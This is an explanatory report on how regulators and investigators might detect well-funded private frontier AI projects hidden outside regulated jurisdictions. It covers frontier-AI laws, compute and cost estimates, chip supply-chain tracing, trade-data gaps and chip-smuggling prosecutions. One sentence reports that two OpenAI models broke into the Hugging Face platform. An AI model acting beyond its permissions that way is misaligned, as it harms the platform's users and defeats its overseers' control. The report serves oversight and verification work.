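# Detecting well-funded private frontier AI projects hidden outside regulated jurisdictions

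## What a hidden private AI project is, and which rules it would escape

A hidden frontier AI project is an attempt to train a model close to the most capable of its time while concealing the attempt from the authorities that could act against it. A private project is backed by a rich founder, a group of investors or a company, without government support. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws on the largest models, but many countries have none. A group that dislikes those laws can train its model elsewhere, often legally. Governments face a harder problem when the group also hides the project.

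### What training a frontier model takes

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones across many tasks. Such a model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, which lasts weeks or months, chips repeatedly run text, images and computer code through the model, measure how far its predictions fall short, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers then reward the model for solving problems or following instructions, which takes more computing. Training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips wired together closely enough to work as one machine, a data centre to power and cool them, engineers who can keep a long run from failing, and billions of dollars.

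The standard measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is an amount of AI computing power equal to one H100. An imagined private project with 100,000 H100e, hereafter the example project, would pass 10^25 FLOP in three and a half days and 10^26 in about five weeks if its chips averaged a third of their top speed.

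Lawmakers have chosen those two numbers as compute thresholds, the size of training run or chip cluster above which a rule applies. More models exceed these fixed thresholds each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) reported about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They expected between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold and between 45 and 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028. Training runs of this size are therefore becoming common, and size alone will not identify a hidden project.

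### Open labs, secretive labs and hidden projects

A hidden project withholds information that an authority could act on, such as who owns the cluster, where the chips went, or that a large training run is under way. An open lab in a lightly regulated country is not hidden, even if it chose the country to avoid stricter law, because it recruits under its own name and releases its models, and a worried government knows where to send its questions. A secretive lab is not hidden either if it keeps its research, customers or sites confidential, as commercial rivals commonly do, but breaks no duty to disclose and would answer a lawful demand truthfully. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised billions of dollars in its first year without releasing a product, but its founders and the cities of its offices were publicly known.

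Only a hidden project needs to be detected. With an open lab, the dispute is over what the law should be. A regulator with the power to question a secretive lab can do so, but with a hidden project it would get a false answer or have no one to ask.

Hidden projects are hard to recognise because lawful but secretive labs show much the same outward signs. Data-centre developers routinely sign nondisclosure agreements with local officials and buy land through subsidiaries with uninformative names, and cloud companies seldom say who their tenants are. The difference is often whether someone failed to tell an authority the truth when legally required to, which photographs cannot show.

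Whether a lab is merely secretive or is concealing something from a regulator also depends on the law in force. From 1 January 2027, New York's statute on frontier models requires the largest developers to tell the state who owns them before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. A developer covered by the statute that keeps its owners secret before that date is merely secretive, but if it continues training in New York afterwards without disclosing them, it is concealing something from a regulator.

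### The rules in December 2026, by what triggers them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA). The law thus covers a project from the start of training, before it has a product, but requires little of it at that stage. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and publish a transparency report when it releases a model to others. A "large" developer, one whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic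 risks from using its models internally.

A lab could spend several billion dollars of its backers' money and still be a small developer under the statute's revenue test if it earned nothing. But affiliates' revenue also counts, and affiliates include anyone who controls the developer or shares a controller with it. If the lab's owner also owned a large company, that company's revenue would be included.

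SB 53's geographic reach is less clear. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that New York limited its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and that California's law has no such clause. Read literally, SB 53 covers developers anywhere in the world. In practice, to enforce it California would need the developer to have some connection to the state, such as an office, staff or customers there. The law also caps fines at $1 million per violation.

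*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an approach that trusts companies to disclose their risk management and lets public bodies check what they disclose. This approach works only if a developer comes forward first. The checking is also limited so far, because no California law obliges a developer to undergo an audit, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The legislature recognized part of the problem and told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in recommendations due by 1 January 2027, whether outsiders could verify who falls under SB 53's definitions.

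New York's RAISE Act copies California's threshold and revenue test. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act adds the ownership statement, which large developers must renew every two years, and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Of these laws, it comes closest to requiring developers to announce themselves before they train, but it applies only inside New York and only above $500 million in revenue. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

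*Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, but excludes research, testing and development before that point. The model's size matters only once it is on the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that the Act presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to pose systemic risk, which means its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it. Article 2 also covers AI systems abroad whose output people use in the EU. This might include a hidden project whose owners sold what their model produced to Europeans, but regulators could apply the rule only if someone learned where the output came from.

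The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A project without turnover would face the €15 million fine, which is small compared with the price of a frontier cluster.

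US export controls require licences to ship advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations, whatever the buyer plans to train. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, would also have controlled models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the framework. A developer in a country where chips can be shipped without a licence would break no export rule by training a model there.

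The United States has no binding federal law specifically on frontier models. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that includes independent audits, but it is voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and it commits only those who signed. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were then drafting a bill to let the government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. If it passed in that form, it could replace SB 53, the only rule here that applies to training itself regardless of where it takes place.

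| Rule | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | Developer abroad who sells nothing inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training run above 10^26 FLOP | In force | Covered on paper, with little means of enforcement |
| New York RAISE Act | The same threshold, for models in New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Outside |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Outside |
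| US chip export controls | Shipping advanced chips to a restricted destination or user | In force | Covered only if its chips needed a licence |
| White House accord | Signature | Voluntary | Outside |

If the example project is in a country without an AI law, and has private money and no customers in Europe or America, almost no rules written for AI apply to it. Kumar and Manning also observed in 2025 that neither the EU nor the US would regulate models that developers train and offer only elsewhere. The project would still be subject to export law, if its chips needed a licence, and to the host country's ordinary law on customs, tax, companies and banking. An investigator is therefore more likely to catch such a project over a false shipping document or a concealed owner than over the training run.

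A project that breaks no law may still have reasons to hide. If it were discovered, its host country could withdraw a permit, a chip maker could stop deliveries and support, or a government could write a rule that covers it. Detection matters even where nobody has yet committed an offence, because it makes these responses possible.

### How a private project differs from a state's

Much of the literature on checking AI work across borders is about governments. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues study how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. They separate cooperative methods, in which the inspected state helps, from unilateral ones such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations. They argue that unilateral methods can show broad features of another state's activity, such as its investment in computing and power,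 but do not reliably reveal what its computers are doing. The same limit applies to a private site, where an image may show a data centre without showing whether anyone is training a frontier model in it.

A government can hide a project in ways no company can. It can close the airspace over a site, classify the work, imprison people who talk about it and exempt its shipments from customs checks. Article 2 of the EU Act also exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A private group has to buy its chips in a market where TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN board. Its employees can resign and talk, its banks must identify their customers, and its creditors and former partners can take it to court.

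A private project has the advantages of being small compared with a national programme and being able to choose its host and later change it. The UN board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction and so sidestep checks that depend on the location of chips or on tracing shipments. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that proves right, a project would not need one conspicuous site. Publicly known frontier training has mostly relied on large clusters so far, so the assumption is more a warning about the coming years than a description of the present.

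The host country's attitude matters at least as much. A secret state programme alarms neighbouring countries, which have intelligence services and a motive to use them, whereas a host country welcomes a foreign investor who brings construction work and a long electricity contract. Its local officials have little reason to ask what the machines compute. Inspection treaties also help little, because a private group does not sign them and gains nothing from mutual inspection. If the host government becomes a partner and lends the project its police and customs service, the project gains much of the cover of a state programme.

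### Who does the looking

No public agency is known to have the task of searching for hidden private AI projects. The EU's AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to model providers the office already knew about. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission has also opened a complaints tool for the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. OpenAI is one of the most visible AI developers. Yet when two of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the Act, Brando Benifei, complained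 that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to Gao (高, 2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Other people hold pieces of the evidence for reasons of their own:

- Chip makers and distributors know who first bought the hardware.
- Customs and export-control officers see what shippers declare, and can make end-use checks, which are visits or record checks to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be.
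- Banks and cloud providers run know-your-customer checks to establish who a customer is and who stands behind it.
- Intelligence services can intercept messages and recruit informants, though they rarely publish what they find.
- Journalists and research groups work from leaks, satellite images, building permits and company registers.

Public lists of AI models are a poor place to look for hidden projects. Kumar and Manning drew their counts from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, which includes a model if, for instance, it is widely cited, has over a million monthly users or cost more than $1 million to train. A hidden model would easily meet the cost test but would be missing because nobody outside the project would know it existed.

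The UN board describes an arrangement in which developers would notify a government or an international body before a very large run, and computing providers would check for the notification before granting access. This would affect groups that rent computing most, because a group that owned its chips would not need a provider's approval. Finland and Norway also lead a proposal, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU backs the proposal and that Washington opposes international regulation.

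As of December 2026, nobody has publicly identified a hidden private frontier project. There may be none, but no one has searched systematically, and intelligence services may know of cases they have not disclosed. The lack of known cases is more reassuring if the detection rate (the share of such projects that come to light) is high, but nobody can measure that rate directly without known cases.

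## How much computing power, electricity, staff and money it would need

A larger hidden project would involve more of the shipments, buildings, staff and payments that could reveal it, so an investigator needs a rough estimate of its size. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would cost less than half a billion dollars but take more than nine months to complete a single training run of 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 500,000 H100e could finish that run in six days, but it would cost over $22 billion and be among the largest data centres in the world.

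The example project, with 100,000 H100e, lies between them. It could train a large model in months, and a billionaire or a group of investors could pay for it. Epoch AI dates the first known data centre of this size to September 2024. This was Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI.

### Electricity and construction

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has about 199,000 H100e of computing power and 237 MW of IT power, and cost $9.0 billion. IT power is the most electricity that the servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling. At the same ratios, the example project needs about 119 MW of IT power and $4.5 billion.

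The three Omaha figures all rest on one estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers often estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. They then use the power and the types of chip the owner had at the time to infer the number of chips, and multiply the power by a fixed $38 billion per gigawatt to get the cost. An error in Omaha's power would therefore change the chip count and cost by the same factor, and the example project would still come out at 119 MW and $4.5 billion. That result depends much more on which chips the site holds and what they cost.

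Of the $38 billion per gigawatt, $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The example project would spend about $3.1 billion on computing equipment and $1.4 billion on the site. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* estimates that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation in early 2025, in servers worth $1.63 billion. At that price 100,000 chips would cost $3.3 billion, which is a rough check on the $3.1 billion figure. A buyer who had to go through middlemen would probably pay more.

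To account for cooling and other equipment, Epoch AI assumes that a facility's peak demand is 1.2 times its IT power at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. At the higher ratio, the example project needs a supply of about 167 MW. Data centres use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, so the project would consume about one terawatt-hour a year. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill would be about $80 million, less than 2% of the cost of the cluster. The price of electricity therefore matters less in choosing a country than finding a grid or power plant with 167 MW to spare.

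Newer chips reduce all of these figures. The first building at Omaha, which opened in 2024, holds about 40,000 H100e on 79 MW. The third, which Epoch AI thinks opened in June 2026, holds about 111,000 on the same 79 MW. The example project would need 198 MW with the chips in the first building and 71 MW with those in the third.

Nvidia's products show the same trend. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 1,453 watts of IT power for each H100 and 2,090 watts for each GB200, a later chip that does the work of 2.53 H100s. The example project could use 100,000 H100s, which need 145 MW, or about 39,500 GB200s, which need 83 MW. If the price of equipment per watt stays the same, as Epoch AI's cost model assumes, the GB200 version would cost about $3.1 billion in all.

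Epoch AI expects a fifth building at Omaha to hold about 400,000 H100e on 79 MW by mid-2028. At that ratio, the example project's power requirement would fall to 20 MW. An investigator who looks only for sites above 100 MW could already miss a project of this size, and will be more likely to miss it each year.

### How long training would take

The length of a training run is the number of operations it requires divided by the number the cluster performs each second. The H100's top speed is 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and twice that for less precise 8-bit numbers. Clusters run well below their top speed because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because equipment fails. The calculations here assume 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each chip, or 40% of the 16-bit top speed. The earlier five-week estimate assumed one-third.

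At that rate, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and a run of 10^27 takes nine and a half months. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. If the project could run its chips at 40% of their 8-bit top speed, both runs would take half as long.

| | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e (example project) | 500,000 H100e |
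|---|---|---|---|
| IT power, Omaha average | 12 MW | 119 MW | 595 MW |
| IT power, chips of mid-2026 | 7 MW | 71 MW | 356 MW |
| Cost of cluster and site, Omaha average | $0.45 billion | $4.5 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Time to 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 6 days |
| Time to 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 58 days |

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI released that model in 2025, and the example project could match its training run in five months. But leading labs seldom disclose the size of their runs, and newer runs are probably larger. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs had stayed on that trend after Grok 4, they would now be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take the example project four years. They may well be smaller,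 since OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI says the growth of training runs has slowed even while companies kept building data centres.

Besides the final run, a developer also needs computing to test designs, data and training methods at smaller scale, and many of these tests fail. Epoch AI found that final runs took a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Even if the example project gave half of its cluster's time to the final run, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 19 months. At that rate, the project could put about 6 × 10^26 FLOP into a final model in a year, slightly more than Grok 4 used.

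Published training costs therefore understate what a hidden project would have to raise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that a cluster typically costs about ten times as much as a frontier training run on it. If the example project's cluster lasted four years, a 29-day run would use up only about $90 million of its value, but the backers would have to pay the whole $4.5 billion up front.

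### Staff, running costs and the option of renting

DeepSeek credited about 200 people, including data labellers and business staff, in the December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, when it had perhaps half the example project's hardware. A larger cluster needs more engineers to keep it running, but not proportionally more researchers. On this evidence, a team of 150 to 300 could do the technical work, though this extrapolates from one lab, whose staff had already trained several models together.

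Operating the building takes few people. *Новый масштаб гонки за мощностями* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a July article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that OpenAI's planned 3.2 GW data centre would create 400 permanent jobs. In proportion, a 167 MW site would need only 21, but technicians and guards have to cover every shift, so 50 is more realistic. These employees need not know what the computers are doing. Apart from the project's backers and managers, most people who could describe its purpose would be on the technical team.

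If the technical staff cost an average of $1 million a year each, 200 of them would cost $200 million a year. The cluster and two years of salaries and electricity would cost about $5 billion in total.

A project could also rent chips. The forecasting company FutureSearch describes a June 2026 contract under which the start-up Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month for access to Nvidia's GB300 chips through 2029. At $3,800 per chip per month, which FutureSearch gives as Anthropic's rate from SpaceX, that would rent about 39,500 chips, or roughly 100,000 H100e if a GB300 performs about as well as the closely related GB200. A lawful start-up may therefore already be renting as much computing power as the example project would use, for $1.8 billion a year. Renting avoids the initial outlay, but two and a half years of rent would cost as much as buying the cluster and site.

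*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that rising costs have priced almost everyone out of frontier AI except the largest technology companies, the labs in partnership with them, and their Chinese equivalents. This is plausible for a group that wants to lead the field. But a much wider set of backers could afford a cluster of 100,000 H100e, as the Reflection contract indicates, though Reflection still depends on a large company for its chips.

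### How far behind the leading labs it would be

The five leading American labs each used between 615,000 H100e (SpaceXAI) and 1.74 million (OpenAI) at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The example project would have had a seventeenth of OpenAI's computing power, about as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2023. This comparison somewhat overstates the hidden project's disadvantage, because OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 computing to serve customers. A project without customers could use all its computing power for research and training, where its disadvantage would be closer to nine to one.

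The gap has widened in 2026. Epoch AI reported in November that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI had only kept pace, it would have about 4.5 million H100e by the end of 2026. It has probably done better, since it committed to spending about $50 billion on computing this year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In November, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW of computing over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). That single deal provides nearly four times the example project's IT power. Colossus 2, the data centre with the most computing power, holds about 1.1 million H100e.

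A hidden project's share of world computing power would also shrink during construction. The third building at Omaha took a year and eight months from foundation to operation. If world capacity continued to grow 2.6-fold a year, it would multiply almost five times in that period, and a cluster planned at 100,000 H100e would open with about a fifth of the share it had when planned. Growth may slow. According to Epoch AI, the new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023.

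### Whether a small share of computing power means slow progress

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, imagines that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and to make AI research public. In one branch, a covert project escapes the agreement with computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of some 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and about half of them serve AI research, so the covert project has about 0.5% of the research computing. *AI 2040* treats computing power as a main driver of progress and therefore expects the project to advance slowly. Researchers with more chips can test more ideas and train larger models.

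The scenario is about evading an agreement between governments, and its 500,000 H100e is an assumption, not an estimate of what a private group could buy. The argument about shares still applies to the example project. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. If that stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the example project would own about 0.3% of it, close to the covert project's 0.25% of all chips in the scenario.

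The main objection is that a project with few chips can use other people's discoveries. This is easier in the scenario than it is today because all research is published. According to the scenario, a rival can easily copy some advances, such as a new model architecture or training algorithm, but not a huge library of training exercises, software designed around particular chips, or a method that works only at very large scale. The scenario proposes that regulators steer companies towards advances that are hard to copy.

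In an online discussion of the scenario by AI Futures Project, one skeptical commenter argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no data for the figure. If the first commenter is right, a limit on large clusters would not stop a hidden project, and an estimate of the project's size would be a poor guide to how dangerous it was.

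Evidence from smaller companies gives some support to the scenario. Labs that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, and so use a larger share of their computing for final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to settle the matter. In a separate article, Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. It adds that large labs also copy small ones by reading their papers, studying their open models and hiring their staff.

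### How falling requirements change the size of a project

A group can also start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the delay in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October. A hidden project that only wanted abilities a few months behind the leaders could download one of these models and would need no training cluster of its own. The example project makes sense only for a group that wants more, such as a model better than any it can download or one whose training it controls from the start.

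Such a group would also gain from cheaper computing. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. The cost of training a model to a given ability is harder to measure and may not fall as fast. If better methods cut the FLOP required by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today, or nine and a half months on the example project's 100,000 H100e, would take about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year from now. The group could then train it in just over three months, or use 33,000 H100e and still take nine and a half months. After two years, 11,000 H100e would be enough to train it in nine and a half months, and with chips as efficient as those of mid-2026 they would draw about 8 MW.

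By the third year the run would need about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the thresholds in California and New York. These smaller projects would only reproduce what the leading labs could do in 2026. To keep up with them, a group would have to enlarge its cluster every year, which would mean more chip deliveries, more construction and more money to account for.

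## Tracing the chips

The example project would spend about $3.1 billion of its $4.5 billion on computing equipment, which very few firms can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, lists the bottlenecks. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now because it would have to be so large and complex. Every chip in a hidden cluster therefore comes from a factory whose owner counts its output.

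Chips are also expensive enough for sellers to track. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, values H100s at about $25,000 each before any smuggler's markup. Each processor carries a serial number, so a maker can match a seized machine to its first buyer. After a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said on 30 November 2026 that it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). A manufacturer's records can identify a machine's first destination, but they do not cover what the first buyer did next.

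### Who holds which record

A chip usually changes hands several times before anyone uses it. TSMC makes it for a designer such as Nvidia, which often sells it to a company that builds servers, such as Dell, Gigabyte or Supermicro. The builder ships the servers to a cloud company or a distributor, an importer takes them through customs, and a data centre installs them.

| Step | Who holds a record | What the record usually lacks |
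|---|---|---|
| Factory | TSMC and the memory makers | Anyone beyond the chip designer |
| Chip designer | Nvidia and its rivals | The final owner, if a server builder bought the chip |
| Server builder | Dell, Gigabyte, Supermicro and others | Any resale after delivery |
| Distributor or cloud company | Its sales and accounts staff | Who stands behind the customer |
| Border | Customs officers on both sides | The true contents, if the declaration is false |
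| Data centre | The operator and its tenants | What the tenants compute |

Chips are hardest to trace in the middle of the supply chain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server builder. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, told a Senate committee that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

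Malaysia has many large data centres but few rules that would let its government learn who uses them. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that importers of AI chips need no licence and that data centres need not disclose their end users. Since July 2025, anyone sending US-made AI chips out of the country has needed a permit. TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* adds that exporters must give the authorities 30 days' notice. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. A chip vendor may therefore know more about a data centre's tenants than the host government does, although it also profits from the chip sales.

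### Counting the world's chips

Because so few companies make these chips, researchers can estimate how many exist and subtract those whose owners they know. Koopmanschap and Barten did this with data from Epoch AI, which had assigned 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. They judged that further work could trace most of these too, leaving about a million, which would be the upper limit on a hidden cluster made of unaccounted-for chips.

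These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI measures ownership in that unit, and it describes 660,000 H100e as about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. The unaccounted-for million could be as few as 400,000 physical chips if they are newer models.

The totals describe the end of 2025. If the stock then grew 2.6-fold, the yearly pace that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, it would reach about 52 million H100e by the end of this year. If 5% were still unaccounted for, that would be 2.6 million H100e. Nobody has published an updated estimate of the unaccounted-for share, which could have risen or fallen, but the upper limit on hidden chips rises with the stock unless tracing improves.

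These ownership figures are statistical inferences, because Epoch AI does not follow individual chips. It estimates total sales from vendors' revenue and average prices, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using financial analysts' estimates, checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending, and puts whatever it cannot assign under "Other". It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A 5% error in the worldwide total would be as large as the unaccounted-for million.

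Untraced chips are therefore seldom hidden. Most chips under "Other" probably belong to ordinary companies too small for analysts to list. Some may not be running yet, because chips are counted once a vendor delivers them to a server builder, and installation can take weeks or months more. Smuggled chips aren't counted under China, because Epoch AI leaves them out of its figures for China and their sellers recorded a buyer somewhere else. If smugglers did move 660,000 H100e, those chips could make up much of the unaccounted-for million, leaving fewer for a hidden private project.

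A hidden project could also use chips that are counted as traced. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, whoever uses them, and a known owner may keep its chips in an unknown place. Epoch AI's survey of large sites had located only 15% of the 20.2 million, though it did not look for smaller sites. There were too few unaccounted-for chips for a secret project the size of OpenAI's, which used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, but the example project would have needed a tenth of them.

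### Comparing two countries' trade records

A shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' trade figures. Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e at the value per H100e that Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro case.

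The method works here because a smuggler has to mislead Malaysian customs to get around the export rules, but the importer in China has little to gain from a false declaration, since selling the chips is legal there.

Mirror statistics rarely match exactly even in honest trade, and several ordinary causes could account for part of the gap:

- Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporters record where they are sending them. If a company builds a server in Malaysia and sells it through a warehouse in Singapore, China may count it as Malaysian and Malaysia may count it as an export to Singapore.
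- Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in the transit country's exports at all.
- Import values normally include freight and insurance, and goods sent in December may arrive in January.
- The customs category for computers covers laptops as well as AI servers, so officials on the two sides may sort the same goods differently.

Freight and timing could explain a few per cent, but not a sixfold difference. The rule on origin is the most serious objection, because Malaysia is a major producer of AI servers. An analyst could test this by checking whether Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to account for the missing $3.2 billion. Until someone does so, the gap is a reason to inspect particular shippers, but not a measure of smuggling.

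### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two others with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the group sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed them on. They say $510 million of these servers reached China in April and May 2025, and that brokers diverted most of the servers the company ordered for the group. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, and assumes that between half and all of them reached China. If the charges are true, one network of intermediaries obtained more computing power than the example project needs.

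Prosecutors said the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it bought at its premises. The Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the company long before the charges became public, so officials suspected the buyer early, though they have not said what first drew their attention. About ten months passed between the spring 2025 shipments and the indictment, and the detection lag was longer for the earliest sales in the scheme.

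An end-use check failed to expose the scheme on the spot. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors say the group showed US inspectors dummy servers in place of real ones that had already gone to China. Inspectors are much less likely to miss such a substitution if they read the identifiers of running chips and compare them with Nvidia's sales records than if they only count cabinets.

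On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a third man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case against Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, and arranged the servers' shipment to China. None of the three has been tried. Liaw is awaiting trial, Chang is at large, and prosecutors describe Shao as a fugitive.

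### The Megaspeed case

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

A gap in an inventory does not prove diversion, because the chips could be in a warehouse, at a site Nvidia did not visit, or with a lawful buyer. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anything from none to all of the missing chips reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported in November 2026 that Megaspeed would audit its inventory to account for all its restricted chips.

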